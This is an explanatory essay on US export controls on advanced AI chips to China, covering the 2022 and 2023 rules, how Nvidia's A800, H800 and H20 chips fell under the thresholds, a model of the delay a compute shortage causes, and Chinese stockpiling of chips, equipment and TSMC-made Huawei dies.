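# Chip export controls on China as a test of denying a rival advanced AI

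## What the export controls withhold and how their success can be judged

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, along with the machines and expert help that Chinese firms would need to make such chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022 and has revised them several times since. An export control requires a company to get a licence, which the government can refuse, before sending a listed item to a listed country or buyer.

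The strategy behind the rules is denial, which means keeping a rival from a capability by withholding something it needs, in this case computing power, or compute. No government had tried this against another country's AI on a similar scale. China is also a hard target because it has plenty of money, excellent engineers and a government that treats chips as a strategic priority. Whether denial has worked depends heavily on how success is defined, and the officials behind the rules defined it in more than one way.

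### Why AI takes so many chips

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine which word it produces next. There can be hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values. A computer runs text through the model, measures how far the model's guess at the next word was from the real one, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Almost all of the work is multiplying and adding. Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

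An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run typically achieves less than half that rate. At 40 percent, a single H100 would take nearly 800 years to do 10²⁵ operations, and ten thousand would take about a month. In *Secretary Raimondo: An Update on CHIPS Act Implementation*, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, spoke of tens of thousands of leading-edge chips for one language model, and the numbers have gone up since. The largest cluster in March 2025 had more than 200,000 chips, according to *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen 2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At Allen's prices of $25,000 to $60,000 each, the chips alone would cost $5 billion to $12 billion.

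These chips are AI accelerators, which the US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), describes as processing logic tuned for AI work, usually together with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and networking. HBM is stacked memory that feeds data to the chip quickly enough to keep it busy. Networking is needed because no single chip can hold a large model. Thousands of chips each do part of every step and then exchange results, so slow links leave them idle much of the time.

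Running a finished model is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but a popular service produces billions of answers, and recent models often reason at length before they reply. Compute therefore limits both how good a model a laboratory can train and how many people or AI agents can use it. A country short of chips might train one excellent model and still be unable to run it for everyone who wants it.

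Compute is easier to withhold than algorithms or data. Algorithms spread through papers and through engineers who change jobs, and anyone can copy a dataset. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) explains that outsiders can detect the buildings and large amounts of electricity that large training runs need, governments can cut off access to the chips, and computing operations can be counted. Controlling compute is still harder than detecting it. Ansari also points out that the export controls assume someone can check who ends up with a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so.

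### A short list of suppliers

Very few companies are involved in producing an advanced AI chip. Allen told NPR (2024) that firms such as Nvidia design the chips, firms such as TSMC of Taiwan manufacture them, and other companies build the machines for TSMC's factories. A stage is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that they can block everyone downstream by refusing to sell.

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Allen's October 2022 CSIS analysis of the new rules, cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Nvidia's hold on the design stage rests partly on software. Programmers write AI software on top of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which solves many difficult problems for free. Customers who leave Nvidia must solve those problems again, so a rival chip with the same raw speed is worth less to them.

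Manufacturing depends on even fewer suppliers. Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits economically, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, reportedly ordered one in April 2018 and never received it. Allen credits the refusal to supply SMIC with EUV machines, which dates from the first Trump administration, with holding the company at a generation of chips that TSMC was already producing in 2018. HBM has three major suppliers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The October 2022 rules did not cover HBM, which BIS added only in December 2024.

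Most of these companies are not American. US law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Every advanced chip factory depends on some American equipment, so a factory in Taiwan that made a forbidden chip for a Chinese designer would risk losing its own supply of machines and parts. The controls were weaker on foreign equipment makers. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together account for nearly 90 percent of world sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced matching controls only in March 2023, which gave Chinese firms months to buy equipment in the meantime.

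### What the rules of October 2022 covered

The rules covered chips, machines and people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced licence requirements for high-performance chips, defined by their processing speed and the speed of their links to other chips, and for computers that contain them. The requirements applied to all of China. Officials told sellers to expect refusal, so the licence requirement was in practice a ban.

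Earlier experience helps explain why the controls are so broad. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to a Chinese military university that builds supercomputers. According to the 2022 CSIS analysis, the university kept building world-leading supercomputers with Xeon processors it got through shell companies. If civilian buyers in China can always pass chips on to military ones, a ban on military buyers does very little to keep chips from the military.

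BIS required a licence to send equipment to any factory in China that makes chips above a set level of sophistication. Factories with Chinese owners faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. A separate requirement covered parts that Chinese firms could use to build their own chipmaking machines. BIS also barred US persons, meaning American companies as well as individuals, from supporting advanced chip production at such factories without a licence. This mattered because chipmaking machines need constant attention from the supplier's engineers. Allen reports that before October 2022 their work could include helping to plan a factory and troubleshoot production.

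The machine controls took effect the same day, the limits on US persons on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

### What the United States said it wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and human-rights reasons for the controls. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens. That rationale does not require China to be behind in commercial AI.

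Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out a wider ambition three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech on 16 September at a summit on emerging technologies, he called computing, biotechnology and clean energy technologies "force multipliers" and leadership in each "a national security imperative". He dropped the older American policy of a sliding scale, which kept rivals a couple of generations behind and let the permitted level rise as technology improved. In technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the aim would now be to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records that BIS repeated the phrase when explaining the rules at a public briefing on 13 October.

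The two aims call for different tests. A military programme may need only a few thousand good chips, so even small leaks could defeat the narrow aim. A national lead in AI depends on totals, and a few thousand smuggled chips would barely reduce it. In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) use the size of the lead as their main measure. They think it describes the administration's actions more accurately than its other slogan, "small yard, high fence", which promised tight limits on a few technologies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, disputes that anyone set a usable standard. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), he complains that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 rules and that their defenders still cannot say what the rules have slowed. Triolo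 has a point about the lack of a standard, since even Sullivan, writing in *Foreign Affairs* after leaving office, argued that Washington needs "a clear definition of success".

### Four things denial might achieve

People often disagree about whether the controls "work" because they have different effects in mind. These effects include exclusion, a ceiling on scale, delay and added cost.

Exclusion would mean that China never gets a given capability, or gets it only once it no longer matters. Some early commentary encouraged this reading; the 2022 CSIS analysis summed up the American message on the AI future as "You can't come." One Chinese model with the capability is enough to refute a claim of exclusion. Supporting the claim is much harder. Because a capability that is missing today may appear next month, China would have to go without it for years despite serious attempts to get it.

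With a ceiling on scale, China could still build advanced AI, but only with clusters and training runs up to a certain size. This seems closest to the original design. BIS meant to keep its thresholds fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that the gap would widen every year without any new rule. Allen later told The Wire China that the intention was to limit China's future capacity rather than crush its AI industry at once. The relevant evidence is the size of the largest Chinese training runs and data centres each year. There is a ceiling if they stay flat while American ones grow, but not if they grow at the American pace from a lower starting point. Test scores are poor evidence of a ceiling because clever algorithms can make up for missing hardware, at least for a time.

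Delay is the easiest effect to measure. The lag is the time between a capability first appearing in the most capable models of the day and a Chinese model matching it. But Chinese laboratories were already behind before October 2022, so only part of the lag may be due to the controls. A lag that holds steady for three years could mean that the controls did nothing or that they stopped China from catching up.

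Finally, denial might only make the same result more expensive. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said that Chinese firms need two to four times the compute to get the same results, which Allen attributes to the weaker Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy. Added cost is probably the least disputed of the four effects and, taken alone, the least useful to Washington, because a rich government can pay. It becomes delay when no more chips are for sale at any price. Liang described something like this in 2024, when he said that the problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. If Chinese laboratories freely chose domestic chips that did the same work at a similar price, that would be evidence against an added cost. Triolo also describes at length the harm to the United States from lost sales for US equipment makers and Chinese retaliation through licences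 for rare earths.

### The missing comparison

Each of these tests compares China as it is with a China that faced no controls, which nobody can observe. Allen thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the controls the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China. This informed guess may well be right, but no data could confirm it.

The critics' favourite claim, that the controls pushed China into building its own chip industry faster, has the same weakness. Rapid Chinese progress after a control is poor evidence that the control caused it, because, as Allen points out, China has also progressed rapidly in industries without controls. The United States put none on the equipment for making solar cells, and Tesla helped to train China's electric-car suppliers, yet China came to dominate solar manufacturing and its car makers became formidable. Timing does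 not settle the matter either. Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory-chip maker, began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 staff working on it full-time, when no significant US control applied to the company. But it acted out of fear of controls, after Washington had taken action against the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018. Allen concedes that the controls increased China's desire for self-sufficiency, and denies only that a stronger desire is the same as faster progress.

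The American lead can also grow because the United States advances faster. Klumpp and Hensing divide American policy into a "promote" half, which included $52.7 billion for domestic chip production and research, and a "protect" half, which includes the export controls. Private investment also adds to the lead. Allen expected five American companies to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026 alone, and spending on that scale would have opened a gap in compute even without export controls. Klumpp and Hensing conclude that the Biden administration's measures extended the American lead, at great expense, but that the evidence is too patchy to show whether they made the country safer.

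The results of the controls also depend on how they are written and enforced. If Chinese firms succeed with chips obtained through smugglers or a gap in the rules, that shows these controls let chips through, but it is weaker evidence of what tighter controls would have done.

### How much delay a shortage of compute should cause

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long a delay to expect. Suppose that what a model can do depends on its effective compute: the number of operations in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Let the frontier's effective compute grow g-fold every year, and let the rival always have k times less. The rival's position today is then the frontier's position at some time in the past, L years ago, when the frontier was k times lower than it is now. Over L years the frontier grows by a factor of g to the power L, so g^L = k, and therefore

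L = ln(k) / ln(g).

For a rival with a tenth of the frontier's compute, k = 10. If the hardware in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, g = 4.5 × 3 = 13.5. Then L = ln 10 / ln 13.5 = 2.303 / 2.603 = 0.885 years, or about 10.6 months.

Because of the logarithm, even a severe shortage produces a modest delay. A rival with half the compute would be 3.2 months behind. One with a hundredth would be 21 months behind, only twice as far as the rival with a tenth. The faster the field moves, the fewer months of delay a given shortage causes, so a short lag can still mean a large difference in what the models can do. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of training compute every six months (fourfold a year) and a halving every nine months of the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition (about 2.5-fold a year). Together these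 make g roughly 10, which would put the rival with a tenth of the compute a full year behind.

The formula assumes that both sides use the same algorithms. If the rival's algorithms are three times less efficient, the gap in effective compute is 30-fold and the lag becomes 15.7 months. If they are twice as efficient, the lag drops to 7.4 months. The formula also assumes equal growth on both sides, which a ceiling on scale would prevent. If China's hardware stopped growing while its algorithms kept improving threefold a year, its lag would lengthen by about seven months every year. A lag that keeps growing is therefore a sign of a ceiling, while a constant lag suggests that China is expanding its compute about as fast as the leaders are.

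The value of k is also uncertain. It should compare the compute used for each side's best model, and that gap may differ from the gap between the two countries' total stocks of chips. If a laboratory with few chips puts most of them into one training run and accepts fewer experiments and users, the shortage hardly affects the lag. A rival can also catch up sooner than its own compute would allow by learning from the leader's finished models.

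### Old capabilities spread while new ones appear

Pilz and colleagues examine the same process in terms of cost. They write about large and small AI developers in general, but their argument also applies to countries. In their model, performance depends on how many operations a dollar buys and how much performance an algorithm gets from those operations, both of which improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

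Falling costs have two effects. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so developers who could not afford it before now can. The performance effect lets a given budget buy more performance, which benefits everyone, including whoever was ahead. If a big spender, a middling one and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some capability X, then as efficiency improves, the big spender gets there first, the middling one later and the individual last. By then the big spender has moved on to something better, so it stays ahead even though the capability has spread.

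As long as a rival's compute does not shrink and it keeps getting better algorithms, it will eventually reach any given level of capability, so denial can only mean a long delay. Export controls can still slow the spread of capabilities, because they leave Chinese buyers with worse chips, more expensive chips, or both. They do much less to slow the spread of algorithms. Leading American laboratories can keep their methods secret, and increasingly do. Pilz and colleagues contrast the detail that OpenAI published about GPT-2 in 2019 with how little it published about GPT-4 in 2023.

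The model has exceptions that matter for a contest between states. Where performance has a ceiling, the leader eventually stops improving and the others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and more computing power has helped little since. If some military use of AI is like that, a lead in compute gives only a temporary advantage. By contrast, in direct competition such as high-speed trading, a slightly better system can capture most of the gains. The model also rests on the assumption that developers can use only what they train themselves, but a company may publish its AI model's parameters or lose them to a spy, and a follower can then use the AI model without paying to train it.

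The value of a delay depends on how the leader uses it. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time to build defences, for example by having the most advanced models find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

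## Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20: chips designed to stay under the limits

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rule within months by offering Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips that were legal to sell because they fell just outside the definition of a controlled chip. When BIS changed the definition a year later, Nvidia brought out the H20, which was legal under the new definition.

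BIS had defined the controlled chips by numerical limits, as a proxy for what the government cares about, the ability to train powerful AI. A company that wants to keep selling will look for the change that brings its chip under the limit while keeping it as useful to customers as possible.

### Two conditions at once

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met two conditions. First, the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to come to 4,800 or more. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process, and multiplying by bit length puts chips working at different lengths on one scale. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion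 on 16-bit numbers. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory.

The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, which gives it a score of 15,832. To get under 4,800, Nvidia would have had to disable more than two thirds of its arithmetic. Slowing the links was much less painful. The A100's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* reports that Nvidia cut them to 400 for the A800. For the H800, a source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that the rate was about half the H100's. Since the H100 runs at 900, that would be roughly 450. (Fudzilla's own conversion, to 300, wrongly starts from 600.)

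*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a 2026 MIT study by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, describes the silicon in the A800 and H800 as "basically identical" to that in the original A100 and H100. The H800 was also made slower at 64-bit arithmetic. That could matter to a laboratory simulating nuclear explosions, one of the uses BIS was worried about, but AI training uses numbers with fewer bits.

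The rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach the forbidden transfer speed, so a software lock would not have been enough. Nvidia told AI Business that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit (*Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*).

### What slower links cost

Regulators presumably included the transfer condition because chips in a training cluster have to keep exchanging results, which makes a fast chip with poor connections look like a bad choice. But links have to be very slow before they account for most of the time a training step takes.

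Suppose the chips spend 80 percent of each step on arithmetic and 20 percent exchanging results. At the A800's link speed, two thirds of the original, the exchange takes one and a half times as long and the whole step takes 10 percent longer. Halving the link speed, as on the H800, adds 20 percent to the step. Halving the arithmetic speed instead would add 80 percent. In practice the loss from slow links can be smaller, because engineers can have the chips send one batch of results while computing the next.

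Halving the speed of the links between chips can at most double the length of a training step, and only if the chips do nothing but exchange data. Slower links therefore probably explain only a small part of why, according to Liang Wenfeng, Chinese firms need two to four times the compute.

Large clusters already had much slower connections between servers. Nvidia's fast links join the eight chips inside one server, where an H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second. Traffic between servers goes through a network card that SemiAnalysis lists at 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second. Anyone training a large model therefore had to keep the heaviest traffic inside the servers, where an H800, with half the H100's link speed, was still more than four times as fast as the network outside. The reduced speed hurts most when a model is so large that engineers must split single multiplications across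 several chips, but they have other ways to divide the work. DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s.

A year after the first rule, BIS similarly wrote that chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer condition. (One of the agency's replies to public comments still describes it as retained, but the text of the control contains no such test.) The A800 and H800 now needed a licence, because their arithmetic had been over 4,800 all along. BIS also gave the arithmetic score a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a tighter definition:

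TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In a multiply-accumulate, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts. The score excludes any speedup from skipping zeros in the data.

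A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to evade. Nvidia could have cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip with a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. Four of them would do the work of one H100. BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A quarter of an H100 has a quarter of the speed and a quarter of the area, so its density is the same as the full chip's.

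CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chip area used to calculate performance density includes all logic silicon made with modern transistors, generally those of the 16-nanometre generation or later, but not separate memory stacks. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 but could not make that change alone, because it would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Performance density separates new, efficient designs from old ones. BIS also exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP was below 4,800.

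For data-centre chips going to China, the thresholds worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
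| all other combinations | | none under these thresholds |

In 2022 BIS controlled a chip only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could miss whichever was easier. From 2023, meeting any one of several combinations of conditions was enough for a chip to be controlled. A chip with a tenth of an H100's performance would still escape, because its TPP of 1,583 would be just under 1,600, the floor below which density is irrelevant. But BIS counts all the chips on one circuit board together, so a buyer would have to spread these small chips over many boards and link them, which would cost much more.

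Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" making a high-performance chip for China, because the rules would expand to cover it.

### The H20

BIS announced revised export controls on 17 October 2023, with a general effective date of 17 November. By 9 November, Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, according to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (TweakTown, 2024) puts volume production of the H20 in the second quarter of 2024.

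A reseller's listing reported in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* puts the H20's speed at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold. TweakTown gives the H20's performance density as 2.9, against 19.4 for the H100. Dividing each chip's TPP by its performance density gives an area of about 816 square millimetres for both, which is consistent with the H20 being an H100-sized piece of silicon with most of its arithmetic units switched off.

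The large area spared Nvidia from having to notify BIS, because at a TPP of 2,368, any chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have had a density above 3.2. A faster chip was impractical. With a TPP of 2,400, it would avoid the notice only if its density were below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of an H100. The smallest of the three new chips, the L2, has a TPP of 1,544, just under the 1,600 floor.

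Because the export rules no longer limited transfer speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the A800's speed. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists this as an upgrade.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | over 4,800 | 600 | licence | licence |
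| A800 | same as A100 | 400 | free to sell | licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | licence | licence |
| H800 | same as H100 | about 450 | free to sell | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | free to sell | free to sell |

The H20 is a poor chip for training. The H100 is 6.7 times as fast, so matching a month-long run on 10,000 H100s in the same time would take about 67,000 H20s. The H20s would also draw nearly four times as much power in total, even though each is rated at 400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

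The speed of running a finished language model depends mainly on how fast the chip reads memory. The model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and for each one the chip must read the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters once, while the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond. The H100 does the arithmetic far faster, but it reads memory at only 3.35 terabytes a second and needs 20.9 milliseconds. The H20 is therefore 19 percent faster at this task, which is close to the advantage of over 20 percent that Patel and colleagues give for one of the new chips, evidently the H20.

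The H20's advantage shrinks when an operator serves many users together, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them but must do separate arithmetic for each. On the figures above, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous answers. The H100 is also much better at taking in a long prompt, since it can process many words at once. But each answer in progress needs its own working data in memory, which grows with every word and must be repeatedly reread. Once the 70-gigabyte model is loaded, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for this data and the H100 has 10.

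The H20's strength at inference became more important from late 2024, when laboratories began releasing reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Most of the extra compute goes into producing words one after another, each of which requires reading back a growing record of the earlier text, and the H20 is best suited to this work. Laboratories also train these models by having them generate and score huge numbers of trial answers, so the H20 can help with part of the training too.

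None of the thresholds measured memory. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the limit does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. The H20 stayed legal to export to China until the US government restricted it separately in 2025.

### How large a gap each rule allows

Del Sozzo and colleagues also compare the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, released in 2025, with that of the best chip it could legally export. Under the 2022 rule, the B300's TPP is 3.54 times as high. Under the rules of January 2025, which kept the October 2023 thresholds for processors, it is 23.6 times as high. Permission to export the H200, whose arithmetic is as fast as the H100's, brings the ratio back to 3.54.

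The 3.54 figure overstates how strict the 2022 rule was because it compares the B300 with chips that Nvidia actually built. That rule didn't limit a chip's processing performance as long as its links stayed below 600 gigabytes a second. If BIS had left the rule unchanged, Nvidia could have sold China a B300 with slower links and no gap in TPP, just as the H800 matched the H100 in 2023.

The revised rule did set a fixed ceiling, which matters more each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. The H20 was 6.7 times slower than Nvidia's best chip of 2023 and 23.6 times slower than its best of 2025. Memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years, so TPP increasingly overstates the H20's disadvantage in running models.

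Chinese companies can also buy more chips to make up for slower ones, so price matters. The B300 offers 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 per chip, but 5.16 times per dollar. A Chinese company with a fixed budget would thus get about a fifth of the computing power that B300s would provide, assuming it could buy as many H20s as it wanted and had the electricity to run them. That is still a heavy penalty for training.

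### A year of legal sales

The A800 and H800 are weak evidence that China can get round any export control, though they are sometimes cited as proof. Nvidia did what the rule allowed, and nobody smuggled the chips or lied about the buyer. The mistake was in the rule's definition of a restricted chip, which BIS corrected in a year.

Longer consultation might have exposed the mistake earlier. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees but did not seek public comment before the 2022 rule took effect. It argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. This is a fair argument, and the companies best placed to spot the weakness also stood to profit from it.

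Whether allowing the H20 was a second mistake depends on the aim of the controls. BIS said in 2023 that it was worried about chips for training frontier models, and by that standard a chip with less than a sixth of the H100's speed was acceptable to sell. If the aim was to keep as large a lead as possible in AI generally, failing to limit memory was a serious mistake, which became clearer after reasoning models arrived.

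The correction required licences only for new shipments, so the A800s and H800s already in China stayed in its data centres. CSET expected Chinese companies to fall back on such stocks in the short term. For training, each H800 was equivalent to nearly seven of the H20s that Nvidia could sell afterwards.

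## Stockpiling chips, memory and machines before each rule

Chinese companies built up four large stocks before the United States closed off the supply. These were the A800s and H800s that stayed in Chinese data centres after October 2023, chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory, and AI chip dies that TSMC made for a company fronting for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. A die is the bare piece of silicon that does the computing, before a factory packages it with memory into a finished chip. A new rule has little effect on a company with a large stock until the stock runs low.

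### Why buyers had time

Fear of stockpiling helped persuade BIS to skip public comment in 2022, but later rules came with more warning. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Washington planned to restrict HBM sales to the whole of China. BIS announced the restriction on 2 December and gave sellers until 31 December to comply. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* compares this to a government "attacking without the surprise" after debating whether to launch a surprise attack.

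Allied governments add more delay. The United States routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment controls because their governments have their own export controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that those governments often match a new American rule six months late or never. In the meantime, Chinese factories rush-order years' worth of machines, and Japanese suppliers earn higher margins on these orders while their American competitors cannot sell. The Dutch and Japanese rules also don't cover re-exports, so a restricted machine can still reach China through a third country.

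China could keep buying Nvidia's chips because Washington was slow to correct a mistake in its rule. *DeepSeek*, Allen's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would take years to design a special chip for China. But Nvidia builds its chips so that it can disable parts after manufacture, which helps it salvage chips with defects. It turned A100s into A800s by blowing fuses. Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule was not having the intended effect, but it took another ten months to correct it.

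### The Nvidia chips

Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China across all its products between 31 October 2022 and 31 October 2023, according to Allen. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, counts 790,000 A800s and H800s sold before the ban, with Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance among the confirmed buyers. If all $9 billion had gone on those chips, they would have cost about $11,400 each. That seems low for a batch that included H800s, so the count may be too high, or Nvidia may have billed some chips to companies elsewhere. Neither figure measures stockpiling alone, because both include any purchases the companies would have made anyway.

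Running a chip does not use it up, so the stock is better measured in years of later legal purchases than by dividing the units held by yearly use. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the stock of 790,000 chips equals at least 1.6 million H20s if all were A800s, and 5.3 million if all were H800s. For training, the stock was therefore worth between 1.6 and 5.3 years of H20 purchases at the 2024 rate.

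### The machines

SMIC bought its deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV, from ASML before the Dutch controls took effect in mid-2023. In December 2024 industry sources told Allen that SMIC had enough of them to process 85,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into dies) a month at its two advanced factories.

SMIC was short of American machines for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers on a wafer. BIS had banned sales of some of these machines to all of China but restricted others only for certain buyers and uses. Two lesser-known Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, could still buy this second group. They told American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres, and denied any affiliation with Huawei. They then bought far more machines than their own customers required. One of Allen's sources described the strategy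 as "buy everything you can, while you can". SMIC negotiated to buy the surplus in late 2024 and completed the deal in early 2025. It expected the machines to help raise its 7-nanometre production from about 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000 by the end of 2025.

CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that machines are easier to control than chips because they are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain. This is true at the border, but SiEn and Pensun had already imported their machines, apparently without needing a licence, and American officials had little chance of stopping a sale between two factories in China.

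Other companies stocked up too. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is built. It bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected the US government to blacklist it. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues noted with some exasperation that the government still had not blacklisted the company.

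A stockpile of chipmaking machines lasts until a factory needs more of them than it has. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At that rate of growth, SMIC would have enough lithography machines until about the end of 2027. It would run short sooner if it used many of them on its 14-nanometre line, and later if it kept buying the older ASML models that are still legal to sell to some of its factories.

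### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei got its stock of dies by deception after the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC's chips often end up in products made by companies other than its direct customers, so TSMC can know who its customer is without knowing who the final user will be. Xiaomi phones, for example, contain TSMC-made chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek (Taipei Times, 2025).

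One of these customers was Sophgo, a company linked to the bitcoin-mining hardware supplier Bitmain. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the US and Taiwanese governments in October that a restricted company might have received its chips. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or finer to China. A further rule on 15 January 2025 required advanced chip designs to come from a list of approved companies.

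Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation later put the number at nearly three million, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, and Patel and colleagues later put it at more than 2.9 million. It is safe to say the total is over two million, and 2.9 million is probably closer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers, or only about $170 per die at the higher count.

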